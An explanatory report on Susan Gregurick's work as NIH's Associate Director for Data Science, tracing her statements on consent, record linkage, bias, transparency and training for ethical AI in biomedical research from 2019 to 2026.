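# Susan Gregurick's views on responsible, ethical and trustworthy AI in biomedical research

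## Susan Gregurick's role at NIH and the basic concepts

Susan Gregurick is Associate Director for Data Science at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research. Gregurick discusses the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly in terms of the data used to build models. In *NIH Data Science Strategic Plan Overview*, Gregurick (2024) told NIH-funded researchers that progress speeds up when scientists apply new methods to "data that includes everyone". GovCIO Media & Research's *New NIH Strategic Plan Drives Fair Data Ecosystem* reported a related aim, to build trustworthy AI models that reduce bias.

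Gregurick also directs NIH's Office of Data Science Strategy (ODSS), and in nearly all of these statements she is speaking for the agency. Their influence depends on what the office can do.

### Career

Gregurick trained as a computational chemist, studying molecules by simulating them. NIH's *Selection of Dr. Susan Gregurick* (2019), a statement by Francis Collins, then NIH's director, describes her later career. She was a professor at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, from 2000 to 2007. Until 2013, she oversaw the Department of Energy's Systems Biology Knowledgebase, a framework for combining data, models and simulations. She then joined NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences to head the division that covered biophysics, computing in biology and new biomedical technology. She advised ODSS from November 2018 and became its director on 16 September 2019, after the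 office had had only an acting director since 2017.

Gregurick has made a career of building shared research tools. Neither Collins's statement nor the official biography, NIH's *Meet the Director*, mentions training in ethics, law or clinical medicine. This may help explain why Gregurick tends to treat fairness and privacy as things to build into datasets, standards and training courses. The biography page, whose latest listed blog post is dated 13 November 2026, still names Gregurick as director.

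### What ODSS can and cannot do

NIH consists of institutes and centres, each with its own field and director, and ODSS coordinates their work on data. ODSS also leads the work on NIH's Strategic Plan for Data Science. NIH (2025) organised the current version around five goals for 2025 to 2030. According to NIH's *Scientific Data Council*, a committee of senior officials and data scientists is responsible for developing the plan. Gregurick co-chairs the committee with Michael Chiang, director of the National Eye Institute, and an ODSS staff member is its executive secretary, so the office has a large say in the text.

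ODSS also has money, though it cannot award grants. According to NIH's guide for applicants, *Office of Data Science Strategy (ODSS)*, an institute makes the award, and ODSS may add funds if the project matters to more than one institute's field. Administrative supplements, which are extra money for a project that already has a grant, work the same way. NIH programme staff must bring the request to ODSS, which will not consider one sent directly by a researcher.

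Between 2021 and 2023, three programmes on the ODSS list of AI initiatives gave $54 million to 152 investigators, about $355,000 each, according to figures NIH (2024) presented to its director's advisory committee. One programme dealt with ethics, bias and transparency, another with making existing data ready for AI, and the third with the shortage of people trained in data governance. The sums are modest for NIH, which spent nearly $400 million on AI-related research grants in a single year, according to Gregurick in HealthTech's *How NIH Is Translating 70 Years of Health Data* (2026).

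The office spends some of its funds on training. In *ODSS AI Programs Overview*, Cutillo (2024) counted 23 awards in fiscal year 2021 for courses that teach researchers to prepare data for AI. ODSS also runs open competitions. One of them, announced on the research portal dkNET in *Join NIH's "It's About Time"*, opened on 1 September 2026 and asks entrants for ways to record how biomedical knowledge changes over time. An advisory council reviews some ideas for new programmes before NIH invites applications, a step called "concept clearance". In May 2021 Laura Biven, the technical lead for data science at ODSS, took a proposed training scheme in data governance through this step, according to published minutes (NIH, 2021).

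Gregurick's role at NIH does not give her authority over the AI products that doctors use. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, including much of the software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment. NIH can attach conditions to its grants and to the use of its data, but it cannot approve a diagnostic algorithm or take one off the market.

Inside NIH, too, others hold much of the power to make rules. NIH's *Data Science Policy Council (DSPC)* (2021) assigns a separate council to guide and oversee policy on data sharing, access and security. NIH's associate director for science policy and the director of one institute co-chair the council, which reports to a steering committee under the NIH director. NIH's *Data Science Policy Council (DSPC) Roster* (2023) lists Gregurick as an ex officio member, alongside the agency's legal adviser and its acting chief information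 officer.

Recent privacy rules show this division of labour. When NIH proposed in December 2025 to settle which data about research participants need special protection, it directed comments to the Office of Science Policy, which is not part of ODSS. That office had catalogued the more than 40 repositories that hold such data and taken its analysis to NIH's leadership for a decision, according to a slide presentation by NIH (2026). The office's website also hosts NIH's *Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of the agency's AI policies that includes the ban on peer reviewers using generative AI to write their critiques of grant applications. Gregurick can argue for rules like these or explain them, but doing so does not commit NIH to them.

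### FAIR, AI-ready and controlled-access data

NIH aims to make its data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable (FAIR). A dataset is findable if a researcher can discover that it exists, usually through a searchable description and a permanent identifier. It is accessible if there is a clear way to obtain it, which may include asking for permission. Interoperable data use terms and formats that match those of other datasets. Reusable data come with enough documentation and clear enough terms of use for a stranger to work with them. None of these conditions concerns fairness, so a dataset drawn entirely from one wealthy suburb could meet all four.

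In Bio-IT World's *Susan Gregurick Previews Potential Elements of NIH's Next Strategic Plan* (2022), Gregurick said the COVID-19 pandemic showed how hard it is to get FAIR data to researchers in time, and added, "We are nowhere close to actually accomplishing that goal."

AI-ready data must also be cleaned, labelled and documented well enough to train or test a model. At the 2026 panel that HealthTech covered, Sweta Ladwa of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute described a store of more than 12 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) that mixes genomes, clinical images and sensor readings. Even a researcher with permission to use all of it could not assume that a heart measurement from a 1990s study means the same as one from a recent study of lung disease. Ladwa's institute therefore built software that converts each source to a common format, and lung specialists check that,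 for example, two blood-pressure drugs belong to the same class.

At the same event Gregurick described work at an earlier stage of the process, to get NIH's research standards into the federal standard that hospital record systems must meet for accreditation. If that succeeds, a routine heart appointment could produce data that researchers can use without converting it first. Gregurick called the effort "almost apart from AI" but said it will drive AI in future. Bridge2AI, an NIH programme that produces AI-ready datasets with ethics work built in, starts even earlier, when researchers first collect the data.

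Controlled-access data are data about research participants that only approved researchers may use. A scientist applies, an NIH committee reviews the request, and the scientist accepts limits on how to use the records. *NIH Requests Public Input on New Human Data Protection Policies*, a notice from COSSA, an association of social science societies, lists the data that the draft policy of December 2025 would put under such control, including genomic data, health and financial information, images of faces and individual records from clinical trials. Data can be both FAIR and under controlled access, provided that the route to permission is clear.

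### Trustworthy AI and the problem of bias

"Trustworthy AI" is the US government's label for AI that is, among other things, fair, transparent, safe and protective of privacy. These qualities can conflict. For example, researners need detailed records about a small group of patients to check that a model works for them, but the smaller the group, the easier it is to identify its members. Officials also stress different qualities. GovCIO's report links Gregurick's use of the idea to bias. MeriTalk SLG reported that Biven, the colleague who presented the training scheme, told a webinar that privacy and bias deserve their prominence but that ethical AI should also bring broad benefit.

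Under an executive order of September 2026, federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and NIH tells visitors to its website that they may see both terms. On these pages, SI refers to all AI, not just AI that exceeds human ability.

Bias here means that a model works less well for some groups of people than for others. Unrepresentative data can hide it. Suppose developers test a diagnostic model on 1,000 patient records, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The model is right about 855 of the group A records and 70 of the group B records, so it scores 925 out of 1,000. A clinic where half the patients come from group B then starts to use it.

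| | Group A | Group B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within each group | 95% | 70% | |
| Share of the developers' test records | 90% | 10% | 92.5% |
| Share of the clinic's patients | 50% | 50% | 82.5% |

The model is the same in both places, and only the mix of patients has changed. Overall accuracy is 95 − 25*b* per cent, where *b* is the share of patients from group B, so it falls by 2.5 percentage points for every ten-point increase in that share. Patients in group B get a wrong answer six times as often as those in group A (30% against 5%), but the developers' figure of 92.5% does not show this difference.

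Reporting accuracy separately for each group would show the gap but not close it. The remedy depends on the cause. If the model did badly because it had seen few group B patients in training, more of their records should help. If doctors had often missed the disease in group B, the records would contain wrong diagnoses, and training on more of them would teach the model to miss the disease too.

Representativeness, meaning how closely the people in a dataset match those a model will be used on, therefore depends on where the model is used. A model trained on a perfect sample of the whole country could still give misleading results at this clinic. Such a sample could also include too few members of a small group for a model to learn from, which is a reason to recruit more of them than their share of the population. AIM-AHEAD, an NIH programme, addresses a related shortage among the people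 who build the models by bringing under-represented researchers and communities into AI.

### The record of Gregurick's statements

Gregurick's views have reached the public through blog posts, slide decks, interviews and press statements. The "Director's Corner" on the ODSS website is the obvious starting point, but it is also the easiest source to misread, because NIH lists 30 posts from September 2019 to November 2026 beneath Gregurick's biography without naming who wrote them. Some posts are Gregurick's own, including the one for March 2026, which Gregurick signed. That post, *Spotlighting ODSS Collaborations with NIH Institutes, Centers, and Offices* (Gregurick, 2026), describes how ODSS reports its joint spending to the institutes' directors.

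Maureen Falvella, NIH's chief information officer, wrote the 2 September 2026 post as a guest. In *Strengthening Trust and Leadership*, Falvella (2026) warned that AI makes it far easier for hostile actors to re-identify people in health data stripped of names. Anyone working from the list of posts alone would credit that warning to Gregurick. Only four of the 30 titles on the list mention AI, the earliest from December 2024, so the talks and interviews matter more for earlier years.

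Gregurick is the only named author of several slide decks, including *Going Beyond FAIR to Create a Connected Data Ecosystem* (Gregurick, 2021) and *Catalyzing data science in research through collaborations* (Gregurick, 2023). Even these are partly agency documents. The 2023 deck, for example, opens with five aims for data science over the next five years, worded like an official plan. Other decks have several authors, such as *Preparing the Next Generation of Biomedical Research Teams for Ethical AI* (Gregurick, Biven and Cutillo, 2024), which proposed a postdoctoral programme in ethical AI. This is good evidence that Gregurick backed the idea, but it doesn't show who thought of it. Christine Cutillo was the office's data scientist for AI ethics and may well have drafted much of the proposal.

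The records of meetings are similarly mixed. Those from the meeting of AI grant-holders on 27 March 2024 are Gregurick's slides, a separate set by Cutillo and a summary in which NIH (2024) paraphrased Gregurick's keynote. Two months earlier, ODSS had held a workshop on transparency in AI. The agenda in NIH's *Toward an Ethical Framework for AI in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* gave Gregurick ten minutes for welcoming remarks. The co-chairs and discussion leaders wrote the report, so its recommendations are theirs. NIH's *January Data Sharing and Reuse Seminar* (2026) announced an hour-long talk by Gregurick on the agency's strategic plan.

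Gregurick's direct quotations in interviews probably come closest to her personal views. Her admission to Bio-IT World about FAIR data, for example, is blunter than official slides tend to be. Press paraphrases are weaker evidence. GovCIO's sentence about trustworthy models that reduce bias is in the reporter's words, and the reporter may also have chosen the word "trustworthy".

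## 2019 to 2022: consent, record linkage and access to data

### Consent for health AI research

Gregurick spoke publicly about consent less than four months after taking over ODSS. Bloomberg Law's *Google Has the Data, but Health AI Researchers Need Your Consent* (2020), published on 8 January, was about medical researchers who wanted to use data that technology companies had collected. Developers often train models on material from social media and other public sources without asking permission. The Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human subjects, sets stricter conditions. Gregurick said the concern was that data "are being used without the originators of the content agreeing".

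Gregurick wanted researchers to make "participants aware they are participants", explain how their data might be used and reused, and get their agreement. She also thought the field would probably need its own standards for consent, covering a project from design and recruitment onwards. These are the ordinary principles of research ethics, extended to people who may not know they are in a study. She did not say what researchers should do when they cannot contact those people, as is usual with data copied from the internet.

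The article's other speakers had different concerns. Camille Nebeker of the University of California, San Diego, described Google's interest in collecting data from residents of retirement communities. Aziz Nazha, an oncologist at the Cleveland Clinic, wanted doctors and computer scientists to understand each other's work better.

Gregurick's remarks closely followed advice that NIH had received a month earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence Working Group Update*, Glazer and Tabak (2019) presented the NIH director's advisory committee with eight recommendations from an expert panel. The fourth was to set up a working group on the "substantial gap" between consent standards in biomedical research and those in machine learning. The panel had found no clear guidelines on when researchers may reuse data, how they should inform participants, or how to handle data from groups such as tribal nations.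 Gregurick told Bloomberg Law that NIH was planning how to carry out all the recommendations, so she was partly explaining the agency's work.

Gregurick's office, ODSS, soon took on some of this work. According to NIH's *Concept Clearance for Artificial Intelligence for BiomedicaL Excellence (AIBLE)* (2020), the NIH director accepted every recommendation and made ODSS and one other office responsible for implementing them. The document proposed a programme mainly for producing new datasets.

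Two NIH offices published model wording for consent forms in May 2022. NIH's *Informed Consent for Secondary Research with Data and Biospecimens* (2022) is voluntary and covers only data that researchers collect during a study, not records from ordinary medical care, which are a major source of training data for medical AI. In *Creation of AI Working Group* (June 2024), Tabak and Gregurick listed the consent recommendation again but reported progress only in datasets, training and grants.

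### Access to data during the pandemic

COVID-19 made access to data more urgent. In *Up Close*, an August 2020 GovExec interview, Gregurick discussed giving researchers a single login for several databases and protecting patients' privacy without slowing research. She expected new kinds of analysis because NIH had made "so much data available in such a short period of time".

She also discussed finding an "honest broker" for the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), NIH's central database of medical records from the pandemic. A broker makes record linkage possible, meaning the joining of records about the same person from separate sources, without learning who the person is. N3C (2021), in *Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage and Linked Data Governance*, set out the procedure:

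1. Each hospital runs software that turns a patient's identifying details into a coded token. Nobody can work backwards from the token to the details.
2. The hospital sends its tokens to the broker, the Regenstrief Institute, which receives no names and no clinical information.
3. If tokens from two datasets match, the broker issues a shared identifier, and approved researchers can use the joined records inside a secure database.

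Under these rules, hospitals decide whether to allow linkage. They join voluntarily, choose which kinds of linkage to allow beyond the removal of duplicates, and may leave. Patients have no such choice, and the rules involve their consent only when a hospital recruits them for a further study. This differs markedly from what Gregurick had told Bloomberg Law, although another part of NIH ran N3C. One practical reason for the approach was that asking every patient would have been an enormous task. According to Tabak and Gregurick, the database held records on 22.5 million patients by June 2024.

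In slides for a June 2021 meeting of scientific societies, Gregurick listed what a repository of human data should ensure. The list came from an NIH notice and included "fidelity to consent", which protects people who agreed to only some uses of their data but does little for patients who were never asked for consent.

### Consent, notification and wrong links

Gregurick's fullest statement of the period is BigDATAwire's *Meet Susan Gregurick, a Datanami Person to Watch for 2022* (2022), an interview dated 15 April. She said that data science, and AI in particular, could "reduce or eliminate many of the diseases and health disparities that we face today", but only "if properly implemented". She did not define proper implementation in that answer, but her next one, about linking records, gives part of a definition. She said that "participants should consent and be notified when records are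 linked", and that researchers should examine the effects of wrong links, which can make disparities harder to see.

These points came from a workshop on record linkage on 29 and 30 June 2021, to which NIH invited researchers, policy specialists and research participants. Gregurick opened both days. NIH's summary, *Workshop on the Policy and Ethics of Record Linkage*, has almost the same sentences as the interview, but it includes the line about consent in a list of issues, next to the unsettled question of whether asking people once is ethical or sustainable. In the interview, Gregurick states it plainly as something that "should" happen. That is good evidence that she accepted the principle, although she introduced the subject by saying she was passing on what NIH had heard.

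Some workshop participants wanted more than Gregurick later endorsed, asking for people to have the right to opt in or out of linkage and to change their minds over time. Sharon Terry, head of the patient organisation Genetic Alliance, said patients "have a right to keep their data on a string". Others stressed notifying people who had never consented, which makes notification a safeguard separate from consent. In her interview answer, Gregurick didn't say whether one consent would cover all later linkages.

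This hypothetical example illustrates the warning about wrong links. A health agency has a list of 10,000 people in each of two groups. It links the list to a separate register of cases to find out who has a certain disease. If the software fails to match a patient to their entry in the register, the agency counts that patient as healthy.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 (10%) | 1,500 (15%) |
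| Share of cases that linkage misses | 5% | 35% |
| Cases missed | 50 | 525 |
| Recorded cases | 950 (9.5%) | 975 (9.75%) |

The recorded rate is *p*(1 − *m*), where *p* is the true rate and *m* is the share of cases missed. In the records, a gap of five percentage points has shrunk to a quarter of a point. If the software missed more than about 37% of group B's cases, group B would appear healthier. A model trained on these records would predict nearly the same risk for both groups. Checking its accuracy separately for each group would not reveal the error if the developers used the same records for the check.

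Real linkage errors affect some groups more than others, though not always. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* cites systematic reviews in which unmatched records often belonged to vulnerable or hard-to-reach people. Another review, *Data Linkage*, found 14 studies that compared ethnic or racial groups. Seven reported lower linkage rates for minorities and five found no difference. One cause is poor identifying data. Missing or inconsistent details are more common for ethnic minorities, immigrants and people in unstable housing, according to *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, a February 2026 study.

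Linkage errors may be much smaller than in the invented example. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* tested the method used for English hospital records on children's intensive care data. The method missed 4.1% of true matches, affecting ethnic minority patients more, and the missed matches led to a 3.8% underestimate of readmissions. If linkage missed 4.1% of cases in both invented groups, the gap between them would narrow only from 5 points to 4.8. Errors can hide a disparity completely only if their rates are high and very unequal between groups, so the more common danger is probably that a disparity looks smaller than it is.

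One study in the *Data Linkage* review traced lower linkage rates among minorities to more frequent refusal of consent. Gregurick's two requirements can therefore conflict, because asking for consent may create the kind of data gap she warned about.

### The argument that consent rules cause inequity

Barbara Evans, a professor of law and engineering at the University of Florida, developed this problem into a general critique in *The HIPAA Privacy Rule at Age 25* (2023). She criticised the widely held norm that anyone who reuses health data should either remove identifying details or get consent. The NIH's Bridge2AI programme supported the work, which was not a reply to Gregurick.

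Evans starts from evidence that AI tools for diagnosis and treatment work less reliably for people who are poorly represented in the training data. People with sensitive diagnoses and people in poorer areas are more likely to refuse consent to research. Past abuses, such as the Tuskegee study that left Black men's syphilis untreated, also give some groups reason for distrust. More recently, undocumented immigrants may worry that leaked records will lead to deportation, and women may worry that prosecutors will obtain their gynaecological records. A consent rule protects these people's privacy by letting them stay out of the data, but it also exposes them to medical error, because their doctors may still use the resulting tool on them.

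Removing identifying details also has a drawback. Without postcodes, for instance, researchers may be unable to tell that a dataset leaves out poor districts. Evans concludes that autonomy should not automatically outrank justice, and that the law may allow data to be used without consent if it puts strong duties on those who handle the data. She considers the present duties too weak.

Evans reports some of the possible replies. Mark Rothstein and Abigail Shoben argued in 2013 that claims about the size of consent bias are overstated. Evans herself says that bias in medical AI has many causes. People who cannot get care leave no records, and one widely used algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were because it treated spending on care as a measure of sickness. Dropping consent requirements would have fixed neither problem. Evidence that refusers differ from consenters also does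 not show how much worse a tool becomes without the refusers' data.

The people Evans hopes to help may also object. She cites a survey in which members of racial and ethnic minorities were especially concerned about consent. PWN-USA (2021), a network of women living with HIV, answered an NIH request for information by calling informed consent the "bedrock of legitimacy" for research on people's lives and biospecimens. It wanted written consent before anyone used clinical data for purposes unrelated to the patient's own health. HIV is the kind of stigmatised condition Evans has in mind. Overriding patients' wishes to get better data could deepen the distrust that makes people refuse, and might lead some to avoid care or withhold information from doctors.

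Better recruitment could ease the conflict, and NIH's Bridge2AI and All of Us, a large health study, both try to include more under-represented people. Evans asks what should happen if people still say no after every effort to persuade them. Gregurick did not address this in her public statements from these years. Evans's critique is weaker against Gregurick's call for notification than against her call for consent, because telling patients about a linkage removes nobody from the dataset. A right to opt out would bring back some of the bias, though Evans expects less than if researchers had to get each person's agreement in advance.

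### The meetings on AI and ethics

While these questions were open, ODSS gathered a wider group to discuss the ethics of AI. It held three two-hour "Micro Labs" in December 2021 and January 2022, and a five-day "Innovation Lab" from 14 to 18 March 2022. NIH's invitation, *Bridging AI and Ethics in Biomedical Research*, was addressed to scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, legal scholars, novelists, filmmakers and other artists. Organisers selected applicants to balance disciplines and levels of experience.

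NIH's *Collaboratively Envisioning AI and Ethics in Biomedical Research* (2022) summarises the results. ODSS accepted 95 people for the first Micro Lab, on who had a stake in the subject, and 100 for the second, which produced 264 questions and themes. The third covered narrower topics, such as how to build ethical models from limited data and what "digital dignity" means in practice. For the Innovation Lab, ODSS invited 31 of 170 applicants to consider everyone who handles data on its way into an AI system. They discussed what a data repository owes to the people whose data it holds, who a search engine's developer is responsible to, and what ethical duties doctors have when their notes become training data. Teams then drafted research projects and presented them on the last day.

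Neither document names Gregurick as a speaker. The summary lists Laura Biven first among the ODSS organisers and names four outside academics as guides. The Micro Labs invitation included an instruction to keep the discussions private, so the public record cannot show whether Gregurick took part.

Gregurick spoke about the consultation four days after the Innovation Lab, in a lecture covered by the University of Miami Institute for Data Science and Computing's *Catch the Replay of NIH Data Science Director Dr. Susan Gregurick's Lecture*. She said it was "vital to avoid biases in the collection and employment of data" and asked for training in ethics and accountability. Her example was the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood and misses low levels more often in Black patients than in white patients. Such an error enters a patient's record before anyone links that record to others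 or asks for consent.

When asked about sharing patient data between institutions, Gregurick said NIH could keep de-identified records in secure enclaves and send the analysis software there. This limits who can see the records, although a model trained inside an enclave may still reveal information about them.

The Innovation Lab produced themes and project ideas, not rules. The first item listed was the need for an NIH framework for ethical AI, more than two years after the advisory panel told the agency to publish ethical principles. Participants also saw value in managing risks, in new forms of governance and in studying how people who work with AI data behave, and they wanted NIH to listen to the communities that its research affects. In 2022, ODSS also offered grant supplements for work on ethics.

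## 2023 to 2024: bias, transparency and training in AI ethics

In the two years after the Innovation Lab, Gregurick referred more often to funded and staffed programmes in her statements on bias, and in May 2024 ODSS asked for three more programmes.

### Data that "includes everyone"

On 27 March 2024 Gregurick spoke to researchers who had received ODSS grant supplements to prepare data for AI or study its ethics. She opened by saying that progress speeds up when scientists apply advanced methods to "data that includes everyone", and when discoveries enter clinical care "rapidly and equitably".

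The slides offer no evidence for this claim, but the likely reasoning is that developers who test a model mainly on one group may learn that it fails for another only after a clinic has started using it. They must then collect more data, retrain the model and test it again. Recruiting both groups from the start costs more and takes longer, but it may shorten the time to a model that works for both. The claim is therefore plausible if progress means tools that work for most patients, but less so if it means the first published result, which often comes sooner from a narrow, convenient dataset.

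Tabak and Gregurick gave a different reason in June 2024, when they told the NIH director's advisory committee that "diversity is critical to avoid harm to some populations". This reason applies even if adding records from a very small group does nothing to speed up research for everyone else, because a model trained without those records could still injure patients in that group.

Neither argument settles how to include people who don't want to be included. When people refuse, the data no longer include everyone. Evans had described this conflict between consent and representativeness a year earlier. In her March slides, Gregurick also called for obtaining health records in ways that preserve privacy and enhance consent, but did not discuss how that might limit who is included.

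In her slides, Gregurick listed "trustable" AI that "reduces bias and risks" among the current challenges in data science. For the next five years, she proposed "social and technical solutions for ethical AI" and a tested method for using synthetic clinical datasets (artificial records that imitate real ones). The slides did not define bias or set a target for reducing it, so they cannot be used to judge whether NIH succeeded.

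Much of the talk was about government policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 on trustworthy AI had given new tasks to the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department. Gregurick was on the core team of the department's AI task force. According to a note on the timetable, the department did not yet have the resources to carry out its plan. The order also required the department to accelerate AIM-AHEAD, one of the two programmes that Gregurick most often cited as answers to bias.

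### Bridge2AI and AIM-AHEAD

Bridge2AI tries to improve representativeness by creating new datasets. Unlike researchers who reuse an archive, those starting a new collection can recruit the kinds of patients whom earlier studies left out, and can decide what to measure and what permission to ask for. According to Tabak and Gregurick, the programme's four data projects had begun to release data by June 2024, and outside researchers had worked with some of it in April. Bridge2AI also had five internship programmes and had submitted a paper on ethics in the development of data and models. These steps show progress in building the datasets, but not whether models trained on the data work more evenly across groups.

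AIM-AHEAD concentrates on the people and institutions that build models. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIH Explores AI Opportunities Through Strategic Plan, Partnerships and Programs*, an article from around the end of 2023, Gregurick said the programme would create "mutually beneficial and coordinated partnerships" to bring in under-represented researchers and communities. Her wording is close to the programme's official goals, so it is better evidence of NIH's policy than of her own thinking. However, BioTeam, a company whose founder interviewed her for a podcast, mentioned her passion for training in under-resourced communities.

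The programme could affect bias in two ways. A hospital or college that serves under-represented patients may gain the staff and computers to prepare its own data, so developers can take those patients into account. Researchers who know a community may also choose different problems to study, or notice that a variable means something different for its members. In slides from May 2024, NIH (2024) invited applications for several AIM-AHEAD schemes, including AI training for clinicians and projects in low-resource settings.

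By June 2024 AIM-AHEAD had supported more than 274 awards, according to Tabak and Gregurick. The awards included 97 fellowships, 42 research projects, 35 community pilot projects and 28 awards to help institutions build up their staff, data or computing. Joint training schemes that used data from All of Us and the COVID-19 database N3C drew 332 applicants for 75 places.

These figures measure activity. To find out whether AIM-AHEAD reduced bias, NIH would need to know which groups' records were added to datasets because of the programme, and whether the resulting models made fewer errors for those groups. A more diverse workforce might achieve neither if its members had to train models on the same data as before. The programme continued after the policy that had favoured it ended, and NIH lists two blog posts about AIM-AHEAD from 2025.

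Tabak and Gregurick also presented N3C as an example of the data diversity that trustworthy AI needs and described it as representative of the US population. Its records came from 84 health systems and covered more than 92% of US counties. Wide geographical coverage is useful, but the records would still omit people in any county who could not get care.

### The transparency workshop

A dataset can mislead someone who does not know how its creators made it, even if they recruited participants carefully. ODSS and an NIH-wide working group on AI ethics held a workshop on this problem from 31 January to 2 February 2024. More than 150 people took part.

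In her brief welcome, Gregurick introduced NIH's updated data science plan and described government efforts on trustworthy AI, including the executive order. Biven then explained the workshop's goals.

*Toward an Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (Hernandez-Boussard, Lee and colleagues, 2024), written by the workshop's co-chairs and discussion leaders, defines transparency as giving people the information they need to make responsible decisions about reusing data and models. This makes transparency a practical place to start. A scientist who downloads a public dataset did not choose the patients, write the consent form or clean the records. Before using it to train a model, the scientist needs to know whether it suits the purpose, whom it leaves out and what the participants agreed to. Nobody can answer these questions without transparency,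 but transparency alone does not answer them, so the paper calls it "a means to an end".

They recommend that anyone sharing data publish a datasheet, a structured description of where the data came from and how others should use them. A model card does the same for a model. The expert panel of 2019 had already recommended both to NIH. The main items that the report suggests disclosing are:

| | Datasets | Models |
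|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why researchers collected the data, and expected uses | Expected uses, and how far the model applies to other health systems |
| Origin | Method of collection, consent and later processing | Permanent identifiers for the training and test data, and for any earlier model it builds on |
| Weaknesses | Measures of bias, imbalance, gaps and uncertainty | Measures of performance, bias and uncertainty |
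| Generative AI | Any use of it | Any use of it |
| Later discoveries | New flaws or limits | New flaws, with a replacement model and a warning to users if the failure is serious |

The report also recommends that researchers identify proxy variables, which stand in for something that the data do not measure directly. The algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were did so because it used spending on care as a proxy for illness. A datasheet that flagged spending as a proxy would have helped developers find the source of the error, though it would not have corrected the algorithm. The workshop's participants wanted a public register of proxy variables that listed the harm each had caused and ways to reduce it.

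Under these recommendations, researchers should record race and ethnicity as people report them, but avoid using either to make predictions unless they can explain what it stands for and whether the dataset has a more precise variable. Developers still need to know patients' race to check whether a model works equally well for everyone, even if the model never uses it.

The same list includes a suggestion to collect data on income, credit history, social media habits and car ownership. Such details could reveal social causes of illness that race otherwise hides, but they would also make patients easier to identify, and some might refuse to take part. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues note that these subjects may be sensitive, and elsewhere they call for research on the trade-off between transparency and privacy.

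They also named obstacles besides privacy. Documentation had no agreed standards and hardly any software to help produce it, so researchers had to write and update it by hand. They had little reason to do so, because it mostly benefits other people. Detailed disclosure might also help someone attack a medical AI system. Too few people were qualified to teach the subject, and the review boards that approve research on human subjects needed more expertise in AI.

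A datasheet is useful because a reader can infer something about a model from its training data. This is harder for large language models because, according to the report, experts do not understand well how the training text affects the accuracy of the output. Even complete documentation might therefore reveal little about how such a model will behave in a clinic.

The participants' main proposal was a permanent public registry of datasets and models, like the US government's registry of clinical trials. Journals and data repositories could also refuse submissions that lack a datasheet or model card. This would directly address the weak incentives, though it would burden small research teams until better software existed.

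The report is less convincing when it argues that the need for trust is the strongest incentive. It says that AI "simply cannot be integrated into real-world decision-making" without effective transparency, yet it also describes AI being adopted more and more widely while developers document their models only sporadically. Hospitals and researchers evidently adopt poorly documented systems, which strengthens the case for requirements.

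The workshop produced non-binding recommendations. NIH's web page for the event lists one aim as beginning to develop "transparency guidelines for NIH awardees" and calls the third working session a "Guidance Session". In the published report, that session is about "best practices", and the recommendations are "opportunities" that researchers can take up now. The wording may have changed simply because outside academics are limited in what they can decide for a government agency.

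Some of the researchers who would have to follow such advice discussed it at the meeting where Gregurick spoke in March. NIH's *FY24 ODSS AI Supplement Program PI Meeting* (2024) records that many of them were unaware of datasheets and model cards, more than four years after the 2019 panel had recommended them. Those who knew about them said model cards made it easier to track versions and find faults, but some feared "ethic washing", in which people complete a checklist and think no further about the problem. Others pointed out that they might not know what to disclose about a dataset until someone had tried to train a model on it, which supports the workshop's advice to keep updating the documents.

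### The first grants for ethics and AI-ready data

The researchers at the March meeting held supplements from two of the three programmes that ODSS later cited as pilots for its training proposals. One made 23 awards in 2022 for work on ethics, and the other made 107 between 2021 and 2023 to get existing data ready for AI. The third, a 2021 training programme, made either 23 or 24 awards, depending on the ODSS document. Ethics awards were therefore only about 15% of the total, although some of the other projects also dealt with bias.

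Cutillo listed bias, community engagement, trust, explainability and equity as the most common subjects of the ethics awards. The programme of the March meeting, on the same web page as NIH's *June Data Sharing and Reuse Seminar* (2024), includes specific supplement projects. One team studied bias in sepsis prediction. Others looked at how uneven laboratory testing affects models, and at bias against blind and disabled people in diabetes patients' records.

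Gregurick and colleagues gave further examples in May 2024. The University of Puerto Rico's cancer centre trained researchers to prepare cancer data from Hispanic populations and build diagnostic models with them, which links training to representativeness. At the University of North Carolina, a team used AI to fill in brain scans missing from a study of child development. This makes the dataset more complete, but participants in the transparency workshop wanted researchers to disclose this kind of processing, since anyone reusing the data needs to know which scans are real.

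### The proposals for training in ethical AI

On 30 May 2024 Gregurick, Biven and Cutillo asked an NIH advisory council to approve three training programmes. They argued that the mixed teams biomedical AI needed, especially for work on ethics, were not forming "organically". They also said that biomedical researchers often had too little training in AI, that traditional courses left out ethics and the FAIR principles, and that the field had a "dearth" of bioethicists and humanities scholars.

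The evidence for these problems came from the research community, and the slides refer to reports of meetings with supplement holders in 2022 and 2024. Those researchers had practical experience, but they were also most likely to benefit from more grants. Still, specific complaints in NIH's record of the 2024 meeting support the diagnosis. Participants said that students received no training on bias and that NIH's own ethics courses were out of date. They also described a "bystander" trap, in which each specialist assumes that ethics is someone else's responsibility.

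Each proposed programme was for a different group:

| Programme | Trainees | First year (fiscal 2025) | Full size | Cost per award per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral award | Researchers from a broad range of fields | 3 awards, $600,000 | 15 awards, $3 million (2029) | $200,000 |
| Curriculum for biomedical researchers | Undergraduates and graduates | 3 awards, $900,000 | 9 awards, $2.7 million (2027) | $300,000 |
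| Curriculum for bioethics researchers | Graduates in ethics, law or the humanities | 3 awards, $900,000 | 9 awards, $2.7 million (2027) | $300,000 |

Postdoctoral researchers would receive three to five years of support for a project on ethical AI. Each would have a main mentor and a team of advisers from other disciplines, so the award would create the kind of interdisciplinary group that was not forming on its own. The two curriculum programmes would teach biomedical students to prepare data, recognise ethical problems and work with other specialists, and would teach students of ethics enough about AI to help design and assess it. Applicants for the curriculum grants would need a plan to recruit a diverse group of trainees.

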